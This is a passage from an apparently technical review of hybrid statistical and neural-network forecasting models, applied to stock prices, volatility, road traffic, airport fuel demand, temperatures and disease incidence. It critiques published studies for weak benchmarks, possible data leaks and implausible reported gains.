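Financial hybrids forecast price levels, returns or volatility, each of which has a strong benchmark. For price levels, the benchmark is the random walk, which forecasts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. For returns, the percentage changes in price, the benchmark is a forecast of zero or a constant average. Volatility is the typical size of returns, whatever their direction, and its main benchmarks are the classical GARCH and HAR models. The evidence for hybrids is weakest for price levels, although papers report their largest gains there. It is strongest for volatility, where the gains are small but past data do help predict future values.

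### Why copying yesterday's price looks accurate

Prices rarely move far in a day, so a forecast that repeats the latest price has a small percentage error. Berger gives the standard deviation of the S&P 500's daily returns in 2018 as 1.1 per cent. If the returns were normally distributed, their average absolute size would be about 0.8 times that, so this forecast would have a MAPE of about 0.9 per cent. A paper could describe this as 99 per cent accuracy. On a chart of 250 trading days, the forecast line would lie almost on top of the actual one.

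Many price studies also report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test prices that the forecasts account for. If daily changes are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the copied forecast has an MSE of $\sigma^2$. Over $n$ days, the variance of the price around its own average is typically about $n\sigma^2/6$, because a random walk wanders a long way. So

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2/6} = 1 - \frac{6}{n}$$

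Copying yesterday's price gives an $R^2$ of 0.976 over a year of 250 trading days, even when nothing about the next change is predictable. The plain LSTM in Lu and Zhang's study did about the same, with an $R^2$ between 0.966 and 0.976 on its five series.

A trader needs to know whether the price will rise or fall, but a forecast that copies the last price always predicts no change. A forecast can help a trader while barely lowering the error. If a model's forecasts of daily returns have a correlation of 0.1 with the actual returns, its RMSE is only 0.5 per cent below the random walk's, and it gets the direction right on about 53 per cent of days. A trader who took larger positions when the forecast was stronger could still achieve a very good annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 before costs. A real improvement in forecasting prices should therefore reduce the error only slightly, and an RMSE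 80 per cent below the random walk's almost certainly means a mistake.

Büyükşahin and Ertekin's pound-dollar results without decomposition suggest that the random walk is as hard to beat for exchange rates as for other prices.

### An 85 per cent gain over ARIMA

In *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*, Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018) compared ARIMA with an LSTM on share indices and economic series, most of them monthly. They trained both models on the first 70 per cent of each series and forecast one step ahead. The LSTM's error was 84 to 87 per cent lower than ARIMA's on average. Papers on ARIMA-LSTM hybrids cite this kind of result as a reason to add an LSTM, although the LSTM in this study was not a hybrid.

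An 85 per cent lower RMSE means a 98 per cent lower MSE. If ARIMA forecast the share indices about as well as a random walk, the LSTM must have predicted nearly all the variance of next month's price change, which isn't credible. More probably, ARIMA did far worse than a random walk or the two models did not have the same information. A random walk would have helped to settle the question, but the comparison did not include one.

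Siami Namin and Siami Namin also found that the number of passes through the training data had no systematic effect on the LSTM's accuracy, which is odd if the network had learned a strong pattern. Berger notes that a closely related paper from the same group trained its LSTM for only one pass. Berger could not confirm the LSTM's advantage with longer training.

### The fund-value study

In *Prediction of Fund Net Value Based on ARIMA-LSTM Hybrid Model*, Zhou and Li (2021) used Zhang's residual design with an LSTM as the neural network. They split 1,260 daily values of one Chinese investment fund, from June 2016 to July 2021, into 900 for training, 100 for validation and 260 for testing. The stated forecast horizon was one day. The RMSE was 1.90 for ARIMA, 0.36 for the LSTM and 0.12 for the hybrid, so the hybrid's error was 94 per cent lower than ARIMA's.

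Zhou and Li selected ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, which is a random walk with a small daily drift. The hybrid therefore nominally beat a random walk, and by a very large margin, but the ARIMA result doesn't look like a one-day forecast. The model's reported Akaike criterion of −2,851 implies a typical one-day error of 0.05 to 0.08 on the data used for fitting, depending on how many days they included. The test error of 1.90 is at least 24 times as large. The fund's value rose sharply in the test period, so daily changes were probably larger too, but hardly by that much.

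The likely explanation is that ARIMA forecast all 260 test days from a single origin, while the other models received each new value. Zhou and Li do not say this, but they write that ARIMA's accuracy was low "after 1000 days", which is when the test period begins.

If so, the hybrid could have won without learning anything. Let $\hat{L}_t$ be ARIMA's forecast line, which rises by a constant drift $c$ each day. If the network simply repeats yesterday's residual, the hybrid's forecast is

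$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{L}_t + (y_{t-1} - \hat{L}_{t-1}) = y_{t-1} + c$$

This is yesterday's value plus the drift, which is what ARIMA would have forecast with up-to-date data. The hybrid's RMSE of 0.12 is higher than ARIMA's one-day error on the earlier data, so the hybrid may have been no better than a properly updated random walk. Checking this would require the random walk's one-day error over the same 260 days, which is missing from the study.

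### A hybrid tested by trading

Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2024), in *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies*, ran a much better test. They used daily data on the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the CAC 40 from 2000 to August 2023. They trained on 1,000 trading days, chose settings on the next 250 and tested on the 250 after that, then moved all three periods forward and repeated the process. This gave more than eighteen years of test results, from about the start of 2005.

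The LSTM received the closing price, trading volume and a measure of volatility. The hybrid received the same inputs plus ARIMA's residual, which comes from the same past prices. The hybrid therefore had no extra information, so comparing it with the LSTM is fair. ARIMA alone received only prices. The trading rule was to buy when the forecast was above the latest price. Otherwise, one version of the rule held nothing and a second bet on a fall.

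Kashif and Ślepaczuk also compared each strategy with buying and holding the index. This is the right benchmark for a trading test because a random walk with upward drift forecasts a small rise every day, so a trader who followed it would buy once and never sell.

The hybrid came first on all three indices after trading costs of 0.1 per cent. Costs of that size can make even a useful forecast unprofitable. If forecasts and returns have a correlation of 0.1 and returns have a daily standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, following the forecast's direction earns about 0.09 per cent a day on average before costs, so a trader who paid 0.1 per cent every day would lose money.

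This is the best evidence here for an ARIMA-LSTM hybrid on prices, but the size of the hybrid's advantage is hard to interpret. The main score squares the annual return, then divides it by volatility and by the largest loss from a peak. Because of the squaring, earning 8 per cent a year instead of 6 at the same risk raises the score by 78 per cent. Chance is also a problem, because even with eighteen years of data the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.23. The three share indices tend to move together, so they aren't three independent tests.

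Other trading studies are less favourable. Kashif and Ślepaczuk describe one on Oslo shares in which a random forest using ARIMA's residuals outperformed an ARIMA-LSTM hybrid. In another, ARIMA alone did worse than buying and holding the S&P 500 over almost 31 years of data.

### A price hybrid from 2026

The evaluation of Lu and Zhang's decomposition hybrid, discussed in the previous section, suggests that the benchmarks in this literature have not improved much. Every model predicted the next day's price from the last ten closing prices, so apart from the suspected leak, they all had the same information. But all eleven benchmarks were variants of the same two networks, and none was an ARIMA model.

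Their trading results suggest that a model can get closer to the price level without getting any better at predicting the next move. Without decomposition, their redesigned LSTM, which has a GARCH model inside it, had an RMSE 16 per cent lower than the plain LSTM's on the S&P 500. But trading on its forecasts of that index gave a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.009, compared with 0.104 for the plain LSTM and 0.108 for buying and holding. These ratios are noisy because they come from a single year.

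### Networks and ARMA on daily returns

Forecasting returns instead of prices removes the illusion of accuracy, because copying the latest price is the same as forecasting a return of zero. It also leaves very little to predict. From 2013 to 2017, the S&P 500's average daily return was 0.04 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.76 per cent. Knowing that average in advance would have lowered the MSE by only about 0.3 per cent compared with forecasting zero.

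Berger, whose simulations were discussed earlier, also compared neural networks with ARMA models (ARIMA without differencing) on real returns. The networks were LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simplified LSTM) and simple recurrent networks, which carry information forward without gates. None were hybrids. The simple recurrent network's lead over the LSTM and the GRU held in all fourteen variations of the simulation. But consecutive returns in the main simulation had a correlation of about 0.8. Correlations between real daily returns are far weaker, so a network that recovers the simulated pattern may have no pattern to recover in a real market.

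For the real data, Berger used S&P 500 returns from 2012 to 2022. Each model trained on about four years of returns and then forecast the next 256 trading days, one day at a time. The test period has only 1,280 different days. The study reports more than 512,000 forecasts because it counts the same days again for each of 80 training settings and includes forecasts for the training period, which make up 80 per cent of the total.

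The table gives the RMSE in each test year, in percentage points of daily return. A dash means that no version of that network beat ARMA on both the training and the test data.

| Test year | ARMA model chosen | ARMA | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | constant only | 1.099 | 1.097 | 1.088 | 1.094 |
| 2019 | constant only | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| 2020 | two lags, two past errors | 2.171 | 2.038 | – | – |
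| 2021 | two past errors | 0.860 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | two past errors | 1.585 | 1.409 | 1.408 | 1.524 |

In 2018 and 2019, the networks improved on a constant forecast by 2 per cent or less. The gains were larger in 2020 and 2022, up to 11 per cent, but ARMA was a weak benchmark in some years. The standard deviation of returns was 0.82 per cent in 2021 and 1.51 per cent in 2022, so a constant forecast's error would probably have been about 5 per cent lower than ARMA's in both years.

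Berger also chose the network settings partly by their test results. Even measured against a constant forecast, the simple recurrent network's error in 2022 implies a correlation of about 0.36 between its forecasts and the actual returns. A correlation that high would be extremely profitable if it were repeatable, so much of it is more likely due to luck in choosing the settings. Berger concludes that a simple recurrent network is a solid alternative to ARMA. The results support that, but they don't show that it reliably improves on ARMA.

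In the two years when the best ARMA model was a constant, its residuals were the returns minus that constant. A residual hybrid would then be just a neural network trained on returns, and the classical stage would contribute almost nothing. Replacing the constant with a more flexible model may not help either. Dong and colleagues, in a 2020 study cited by Lu and Zhang, made more than two million ARIMA forecasts of US share returns and concluded that ARIMA's lack of nonlinearity was not its main drawback.

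### GARCH and networks that use its estimates

Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns because large moves tend to follow large moves. GARCH extends the ARCH model described earlier by adding yesterday's variance:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\, r_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, \sigma_{t-1}^2$$

Here $r_{t-1}$ is yesterday's return minus its mean. Suppose $\omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.90$, with returns in per cent, and that yesterday's forecast volatility was 1 per cent. If the index fell by 3 per cent, today's variance forecast is 0.02 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.64, so forecast volatility is 1.28 per cent. The effect of the shock on the variance then fades by about 2 per cent a day, so half of it remains after 34 trading days.

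Kim and Won introduced an influential GARCH-LSTM hybrid in 2018. Parrella and Wu (2026) describe the design and test a version of it in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*. The hybrid fits several classical volatility models and feeds their estimated parameters to an LSTM, which forecasts volatility. Parrella and Wu's version uses GARCH, EGARCH and an exponentially weighted average of past values, and also gives the LSTM the variances that these models estimate. EGARCH models the logarithm of the variance and lets a fall in price raise volatility more than an equal rise does.

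Here the classical models summarise the past for the network, whereas in Zhang's design the network learns from residuals to correct a forecast. The summary matters because each LSTM in Parrella and Wu's study received only the five latest inputs. Five returns contain little information about a shock from a month ago, but GARCH's variance still reflects it.

Parrella and Wu also built a second version, which uses an ARMA model for the average return and trains it jointly with the LSTM. They tested both versions on four US share indices from 2020 to 2025, forecasting volatility over the next 5 and 20 trading days from rolling windows of 250 and 500 days. The table shows errors relative to GARCH, averaged over the 16 combinations of index, horizon and window. The last column shows how often the actual volatility fell inside a range meant to contain it 95 per cent of the time.

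| Model | RMSE | MAPE | Inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88.5% |
| EGARCH | 0.96 | 0.92 | 85.3% |
| LSTM with returns only | 1.39 | 1.72 | 85.6% |
| Hybrid after Kim and Won | 1.11 | 1.19 | 91.1% |
| Hybrid with ARMA, trained jointly | 0.95 | 0.92 | 85.6% |

Adding the classical estimates lowered the plain LSTM's RMSE by 20 per cent in the Kim and Won version and by 32 per cent in the ARMA version. Some of this gain might disappear if the plain LSTM were given more than five days of returns.

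The case for adding a network to a classical model is much weaker. The Kim and Won version did 11 per cent worse than GARCH. The ARMA version did 5 per cent better, but EGARCH, which uses no network, was within half a percentage point of it. That difference means very little because the four indices move together and the forecast periods overlap.

It is also unclear why the second hybrid did so much better than the first, because Parrella and Wu changed the model of the average return, the loss and the training procedure at once. In their simulations, the ARMA hybrid had the lowest RMSE in five of eight settings, but they had generated the returns with a strong ARMA pattern that the GARCH and EGARCH benchmarks had no ARMA part to capture. A GARCH model with an ARMA mean and no network would have been a fairer comparison.

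For managing risk, a reliable range may matter more than a slightly better central forecast. The ARMA hybrid's ranges contained the actual volatility about 86 per cent of the time instead of 95. Kim and Won's design did better, and two adjustments raised its coverage to 92.5 per cent, but its ranges were then 44 per cent wider than GARCH's.

### The missing comparison with HAR

HAR models, the linear regressions on past volatility described earlier, are a stronger test for these hybrids. For daily data, *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?* (2026) uses averages over the last 5, 21 and 63 trading days, so four coefficients cover three months of history. HAR models usually use daily volatility estimated from many returns within the day, which is far more precise than an estimate from one daily return.

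Parrella and Wu did not include a HAR model. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of the next 5 or 20 daily returns, which is a noisy target. Even if returns were normal and their true volatility were constant and known exactly, the measured value would typically differ from its average by 36 per cent over five days and 16 per cent over 20 days. This noise hides differences between models, so a test using intraday returns could rank the hybrids differently.

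Studies of other machine-learning methods suggest that HAR would be hard to beat. *HARd to Beat* (2024) compared HAR with several of these methods on 1,445 shares, testing forecasts from January 2022 to November 2023. A carefully fitted HAR model remained a very robust benchmark, including when the researchers measured the forecasts' value to an investor after trading costs. They suggest that the extra complexity of machine learning may worsen forecasts when the models have little information beyond past volatility. According to Berger, Vortelinos's 2017 comparison of HAR with neural networks gave mixed results.

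Results for a hybrid built on HAR are also mixed. In Lian and colleagues' hourly experiment, adding an LSTM trained on HAR's residuals made the forecasts worse, although an LSTM trained directly on volatility beat HAR. Neither LSTM used GARCH estimates as inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how Kim and Won's design would compare with HAR.

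## Traffic and other strongly seasonal series

Road traffic is far easier to forecast than share prices because most people travel at similar times each day and week. A good traffic model has to capture these cycles first, and a hybrid can look impressive just because the ARIMA model it is compared with leaves them out. On shared public data, the best-tested hybrid ranks first on two of six data sets, but most of the accuracy comes from including the time and the traffic on neighbouring roads as inputs.

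Traffic also offers more data than most series in this literature. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 values a day, and a city may have hundreds of sensors. Congestion spreads between roads, so readings from one road can help predict congestion on another. An ARIMA model fitted to a single sensor's data can't use readings from other roads. Seasonal patterns don't help predict crashes and closures either, because these don't follow a regular schedule.

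Suppose a road carries an average of 1,200 vehicles between 7 and 8 on Monday mornings and 1,800 between 8 and 9. This Monday, 1,320 vehicles passed in the first hour, 120 more than average. The naive forecast for the next hour is 1,320, while the historical average for that hour and weekday is 1,800. If half of any deviation usually lasts into the next hour, a better forecast is 1,800 + 0.5 × 120 = 1,860. This method needs only a table of averages and one coefficient, so a hybrid traffic model should have to beat it.

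### Choosing between several ARIMA models

*The KARIMA method* (Van der Voort, Dougherty and Watson, 1996) describes one of the first traffic hybrids, which used a neural network to choose an ARIMA model rather than to correct one. The network is a Kohonen map, also called a self-organising map, and each of its units stores a typical traffic pattern. During training, the unit closest to each new pattern moves towards it, and neighbouring units move a little too, so nearby units come to represent similar traffic. The method then groups the units into classes and fits a separate ARIMA model to each class.

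The reason is that traffic behaves differently in different states. On a half-empty motorway, a rise in flow may well continue, but near capacity it can't. A single ARIMA model has to use the same coefficients in both states. The design resembles the threshold models described earlier, except that the map finds the states.

The journal version, *Combining Kohonen Maps with ARIMA Time-Series Models to Forecast Traffic Flow*, reports forecasts for a French motorway half an hour and an hour ahead. The hybrid was much more accurate than a single ARIMA model or a standard neural network, and about as accurate as other layered models. It usually needed only two to four classes, which makes it easy to retrain as traffic changes. Some of the gain may have come from the classes reflecting the time of day, which a forecaster could give to a model directly as an input.

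### Hybrids from 2025 and 2026

Recent traffic hybrids mostly correct residuals or forecast components separately. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain in *A Decomposition-Driven Hybrid Framework Based on STL for Accurate Traffic Flow Forecasting*. They split 998 traffic counts from one New York intersection into a trend, a seasonal component and a residual. They forecast the trend with an LSTM, the seasonal component with ARIMA, and the residual with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Multiplying the three forecasts gave an RMSE of 0.38 on the last 199 counts, compared with 3.45 for an LSTM alone and 4.81 for ARIMA alone.

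The design makes this result hard to believe. The counts cover 32 days, or about 31 a day, but the seasonal component repeats every ten counts, which matches neither a daily nor a weekly cycle. This component changes the forecast by 3 per cent at most, so ARIMA contributes very little. The residual, which Yuan and colleagues describe as random, moves traffic up or down by as much as 40 per cent, yet XGBoost must have predicted it almost exactly for the error to be so small. Yuan and colleagues appear to have decomposed the whole series before dividing it into training and test data, which would give the components information from later counts.

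Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *A Hybrid Framework Integrating Traditional Models and Deep Learning*, used a public data set of hourly road occupancy from 862 sensors. They fitted ARIMA to each sensor, then trained an LSTM or a transformer to predict the residuals from a week of past residuals. Fourteen days ahead, the hybrid's MSE was 0.1998, compared with 0.4427 for ARIMA and 0.2034 for TimesNet, the best of the nine other methods. The hybrid's error was less than half of ARIMA's but only 1.8 per cent lower than that of TimesNet, a single modern network. In the text, however, they claim a reduction of over 15 per cent against the best benchmark on this data set.

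A correction based on recent residuals normally fades long before fourteen days. It may have lasted here because ARIMA had missed the weekly cycle, which the network could then learn from the residuals. Liu and colleagues write that a basic linear model might miss the change from weekdays to weekends. They did not include a forecast that repeats the value from two weeks earlier, which would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the weekly cycle. The hybrid's MAE and MSE are both 55 per cent below ARIMA's, which is odd because halving every error would cut the MSE by 75 per cent.

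*Coupling TS and ML Models for Short term Traffic Flow Prediction* (Sasanya, 2026) covers more roads, with hourly counts in both directions from 20 American corridors. None of the models is a neural network, but the hybrids follow the same residual design, with either the statistical or the machine-learning model going first. A hybrid was selected for 31 of the 40 series. However, three statistical and three machine-learning models can form 18 ordered pairs, compared with only six single models. If Sasanya tried them all and every model was equally good, a hybrid would come first on about 30 series by chance.

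### What the clock and calendar can do alone

Traffic researchers already use simple seasonal benchmarks. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (2025) uses the value from a day or a week earlier as a benchmark, and *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) uses the average for the same time of day. The second paper also compares its model with ARIMA and six neural networks, but not with an ARIMA hybrid.

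In *Predicting urban traffic flow with classical and machine learning models*, Mammadov, Huseyn and colleagues (2026) show how much the right inputs can improve a single model. They forecast hourly traffic on Interstate 94 in Minnesota, using 48,204 observations from 2012 to 2018 and testing on the last tenth.

| Model | Seasonal information | MAE, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | same hour yesterday | 585 |
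| Autoregression | past values only | 353 |
| SARIMA | daily cycle | 298 |
| LSTM | last 24 hours | 179 |
| Random forest | hour, weekday, holidays, same hour last week | 146 |

The random forest's error was 51 per cent below SARIMA's. The random forest also received weather data, but recent traffic and the time of day mattered most. Both benchmarks were weaker than they needed to be, because the SARIMA model had no weekly cycle and the naive forecast for Monday repeated Sunday's traffic. A network trained on this SARIMA model's residuals could probably have reduced its error greatly by learning the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the random forest achieved its lower error as a single model with calendar inputs.

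### Ranking on the shared data sets

Most research on traffic forecasting uses the same few public data sets from California. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain traffic speeds, while PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 contain vehicle counts. The leading models are graph neural networks, which learn how traffic on one road affects another by passing information between connected sensors.

Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, tested residual hybrids on all six. Their linear model is an autoregression on the last twelve values, which cover an hour, plus a smooth daily curve made of sines and cosines:

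$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = c_h + \sum_{i=0}^{11}\phi_{h,i}\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_{h,k}\sin\frac{2\pi k(t+h)}{288} + b_{h,k}\cos\frac{2\pi k(t+h)}{288}\right]$$

The linear model has separate coefficients for each horizon $h$. A graph network then receives its recent errors and predicts a correction. The table gives the MAE averaged over the next hour. STID is a plain multilayer perceptron that learns a code for each sensor, time of day and day of the week. It uses no road map. D²STGNN is a more elaborate graph network.

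| Data set | Linear model | STID | D²STGNN | Graph WaveNet alone | Graph WaveNet hybrid | Hybrid's rank among 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.75 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 6th |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.60 | joint 7th |
| PEMS03 | 17.08 | 15.33 | 14.63 | 14.59 | 14.38 | 1st |
| PEMS04 | 22.01 | 18.35 | 18.32 | 18.80 | 18.46 | 3rd |
| PEMS07 | 24.52 | 19.61 | 19.49 | 20.44 | 20.21 | 4th |
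| PEMS08 | 17.90 | 14.21 | 14.10 | 14.67 | 13.95 | 1st |

Martin and colleagues write that the hybrids "consistently beat other models", but their results show this on only two data sets. The hybrid's error was 1 to 5 per cent lower than that of Graph WaveNet alone on the four vehicle-count sets and about 1 per cent higher on the two speed sets. The figures for Graph WaveNet alone come from an earlier benchmark study, so differences in training may explain some of these small gaps. STID and the hybrid each did better on three data sets, although STID had the advantage of using the day of the week as an input.

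Other changes made more difference. Adding the daily curve lowered the plain autoregression's error by 8 to 9 per cent on speeds and 20 to 22 per cent on vehicle counts. The best model on each data set had an error 16 to 27 per cent lower than the autoregression with the curve. This is a fair case for using a network on traffic data, but a much weaker case for fitting an autoregression first.

Martin and colleagues' hybrids also differ from those that most papers propose, because they combine an autoregression with graph networks, which share information across sensors. The team tested an LSTM alone on the traffic data, but not an LSTM that corrects ARIMA. The LSTM alone had an error 8 to 21 per cent higher than the Graph WaveNet hybrid's.

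### Correcting this Monday with last Monday's error

Some traffic hybrids use the reverse order described earlier, with a linear model correcting the network. Zheng, Choi and Sun (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Traffic Forecasting Models with Dynamic Regression*, found that Graph WaveNet's errors on PEMS08 were only weakly related to its errors an hour or a day earlier, but strongly related to those a week earlier. For one sensor and horizon, their correction is roughly

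$$\hat{y}_t = f_t + a\,(y_{t-w} - f_{t-w})$$

Here $f$ is the network's forecast and $w$ is one week. If the forecast for last Monday at 8 was 100 vehicles too low and $a$ is 0.4, the correction adds 40 vehicles to the forecast for this Monday at 8. The full version also lets errors at one sensor affect forecasts at another, and trains the correction together with the network.

This lowered Graph WaveNet's MAE on PEMS08 by 9 per cent for forecasts five minutes ahead and by 12 per cent for forecasts an hour ahead. In an ablation, most of the gain came from the correction, and the rest came from a separate model of how errors at different sensors vary together. On PEMS03, where Zheng and colleagues used the error from a day earlier, the gain was under 2 per cent.

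The correction gives the network information it lacked. In Zheng and colleagues' setup, the network's only input is the last hour of traffic, so it has no data from the previous week. Adding the weekday or last week's values as inputs might have given the same improvement without a model of the residuals, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Jet fuel at Copenhagen Airport

Fuel demand at an airport also follows a weekly cycle, but the data are daily and much scarcer. In *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting*, Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci forecast demand for a fuel distributor that must plan its purchases a month ahead. They studied a flag carrier, a low-cost carrier and all the distributor's customers at Copenhagen Airport. They tested each case on 90 days, forecasting 30 days at a time and adding the actual values to the data before the next forecast.

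They fitted either SARIMA with a seven-day season or SARIMAX, which adds outside information such as the number of scheduled flights. They then used an LSTM to forecast the residuals. The seven models also include two versions of Prophet, a Facebook model that adds up a trend, seasonal curves and holiday effects. The table shows the RMSE on scaled data.

| Customer | SARIMA | SARIMAX | LSTM, past demand only | LSTM with outside information | Hybrid | Hybrid's rank among seven |
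|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag carrier | 0.971 | 1.180 | 1.030 | 1.083 | 0.975 | 2nd |
| Low-cost carrier | 0.253 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.443 | 6th |
| All customers | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.543 | 2nd |

The hybrid did worse every time than the statistical model it was meant to correct. The researchers warn of this outcome when the residuals are pure noise. For the flag carrier, the LSTM predicted only a few of the residuals correctly, and the researchers concluded that the rest were mostly noise. The LSTM did little harm there, presumably because its corrections were small.

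For the low-cost carrier, the hybrid's error was 0.443, 75 per cent higher than SARIMA's 0.253. If the LSTM's corrections were unrelated to SARIMA's actual errors, their typical size was √(0.443² − 0.253²), or about 0.36, which is larger than the errors they were supposed to correct. The data include the months when the pandemic stopped most flights, so the LSTM may have learned from very large residuals that did not help predict the test period.

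A plain average of the statistical forecast and the better LSTM's forecast would have been safer than the hybrid. For the low-cost carrier and for all customers, the average would have had a lower RMSE however correlated the two models' errors were. For the flag carrier, it would have had a lower RMSE if the correlation was below about 0.9.

Reliable outside information helped more than a second model. For all customers, adding flight schedules and airline details lowered SARIMA's error by 11 per cent. The flag carrier's schedule was unreliable, and including it made the forecasts worse. The best model for all customers had a symmetric MAPE of 6.4 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the distributor's own method. Ninety days is a short period, and there was no seasonal naive forecast for comparison, but the result is useful because the researchers reported a hybrid that was outperformed.

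### New York temperatures

Rajeev, Ashoka and Tiparaddi (2026), in *Hybrid SARIMA—LSTM Model for Local Weather Forecasting*, tried to make a residual correction safe over a long horizon. They used daily temperatures in New York from 2020 to 2023 and forecast the last 293 days from a single origin. An LSTM used fourteen days of weather data to predict SARIMA's next residual, and each forecast became an input for the following day.

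Errors can grow quickly in such a loop, so they made the correction fade. It applies in full for five days, and from day six each prediction is multiplied by a decay factor of 0.92. If the factor compounds, which it must for the correction to fade, the hybrid forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \hat{L}_{t+h} + 0.92^{\,h-5}\,\hat{e}_{t+h} \quad \text{for } h > 5$$

where $\hat{L}$ is SARIMA's forecast and $\hat{e}$ is the LSTM's prediction of its error. The weight halves about every eight days. By day 30 it is 12 per cent, and by day 60 it is 1 per cent, so for most of the test the hybrid is practically SARIMA. This is sensible, because no recent residual says much about the weather two months later.

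The hybrid's MAE was 2.41°C, compared with 2.65°C for SARIMA and 8.01°C for the LSTM alone, but its RMSE of 3.33°C was almost the same as SARIMA's 3.34°C. Even the 9 per cent gain in MAE is hard to reconcile with the fading. A reduction of 0.24°C a day adds up to 70°C over 293 days, but the weights add up to only 16.5 days of full correction. To produce that reduction, the LSTM's predictions before fading would have to average at least 4.3°C, well above SARIMA's average error.

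It is also unclear how Rajeev and colleagues obtained the LSTM's inputs for later days. These include dew point, wind, visibility and air pressure, but the LSTM predicts only the residual, not these variables. They say that the forecast used no future observations. If they used the measured values by mistake, this would be a serious leak, because dew point and temperature tend to move together.

The benchmarks are weak. SARIMA used a twelve-day season, which has no obvious reason in daily temperatures, and a sine and a cosine for the yearly cycle. The study did not compare its forecasts with the average temperature on the same date in earlier years, which is the obvious benchmark for a forecast months ahead. The LSTM was also wrong by 8°C on average, even though its inputs included the time of year, so beating it is not meaningful.

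### When removing the season helps a network

Removing the season statistically helps a network mainly when the network can't learn the cycle itself. Martin and colleagues' results on WikiMaths, a data set of daily visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages, illustrate this. The series has a weekly cycle, and each network's input covers only the last eight days, little more than one cycle. Training an LSTM on SARIMA's residuals lowered its MSE from 0.504 to 0.457, which was also below SARIMA's 0.479. But the same treatment slightly raised a graph network's MSE, from 0.443 to 0.446. Graph WaveNet, used without SARIMA, had the lowest MSE of all, at 0.431.

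Removing the seasonal pattern also adds error, because the pattern has to be estimated. PEMS08 covers 62 days, with about 37 used for training, so a forecaster who subtracts the average for each five-minute slot of the week has only five or six values per average. If weeks vary independently around a stable pattern, a forecast based on a five-week average has an error variance 20 per cent higher than one based on the true pattern. With a year of data, the increase is only 2 per cent. A smooth daily curve has far fewer coefficients to estimate, and a network shared across sensors can learn a common pattern from all of them.

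Subtracting the value one season earlier, as SARIMA often does, is riskier if the chosen season is wrong. If temperature has no twelve-day cycle, the difference between today's temperature and the temperature twelve days ago contains the random variation of both days. When those variations are unrelated, the difference has twice the variance of a single day's variation. SARIMA's moving-average terms can undo much of this, but a network trained directly on the differences would have to learn to do so.

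A seasonal pattern may change even if it was estimated correctly. After a disruption such as the pandemic, removing the old weekly pattern leaves the network with large, misleading residuals. Smyl's winning M4 entry dealt with part of this problem by updating the seasonal factors as new values arrived and training them together with the network. With a fixed statistical adjustment, the forecaster has to re-estimate the seasonal pattern at each forecast origin, using only past data.

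A fair test gives the same network the hour, the weekday and the value one season earlier, and compares its forecasts with and without first removing the seasonal pattern. For a short series with a stable cycle, removing the pattern with a statistical model may well improve the forecasts, because that model has few coefficients to estimate. With years of traffic data from hundreds of sensors, the network can usually learn the cycle from the time and date.

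## Health: disease incidence and epidemics

Disease records are much shorter than traffic records, since a health department that counts cases monthly gets only twelve values a year. Published hybrids for disease data usually report lower errors than ARIMA, but often on only six to twelve months of test data. US health agencies also run stricter tests, in which teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Combining many teams' forecasts has been the most dependable approach in those tests, and autoregressive models have often done well.

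### Why outbreaks are hard to correct

Even a large surveillance system may provide little usable history. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, note that the US data on flu and COVID-19 hospital admissions begin in 2020 and that the pandemic distorted the first two seasons, which effectively left forecasters with two seasons to learn from. A network may be trained on hundreds of weekly values from different states, but those values come from the same few epidemics.

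The newest values are also unreliable because some reports arrive late. Suppose ARIMA forecast 1,000 admissions for last week and the first count is 900. The residual is −100, so the network may lower next week's forecast. Late reports then raise the count to 1,050, making the true residual +50. The missing 150 admissions distorted both parts of the hybrid forecast, because ARIMA uses last week's count and the network uses last week's residual. This problem does not arise in studies that use final figures downloaded years later.

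Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group behind CMU-TimeSeries, found that one of its models would have scored about 20 per cent better in the 2024–25 flu season with the later, revised data. Revisions aren't always large, though. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 94 per cent of updates in the first season and 83 per cent in the second changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions.

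A new variant or a lockdown causes a different problem. While cases accelerate, ARIMA tends to forecast too low, and a network can learn to raise the forecast after a run of positive residuals. When a lockdown stops the growth, that run is still in the network's input, so the network raises a forecast that is already too high. It could learn to recognise the turn only from earlier turns, and there may be only two or three. In 2024–25, Delphi's models predicted the downturn in flu far too early, and forecasting errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it.

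### Hybrids for endemic diseases

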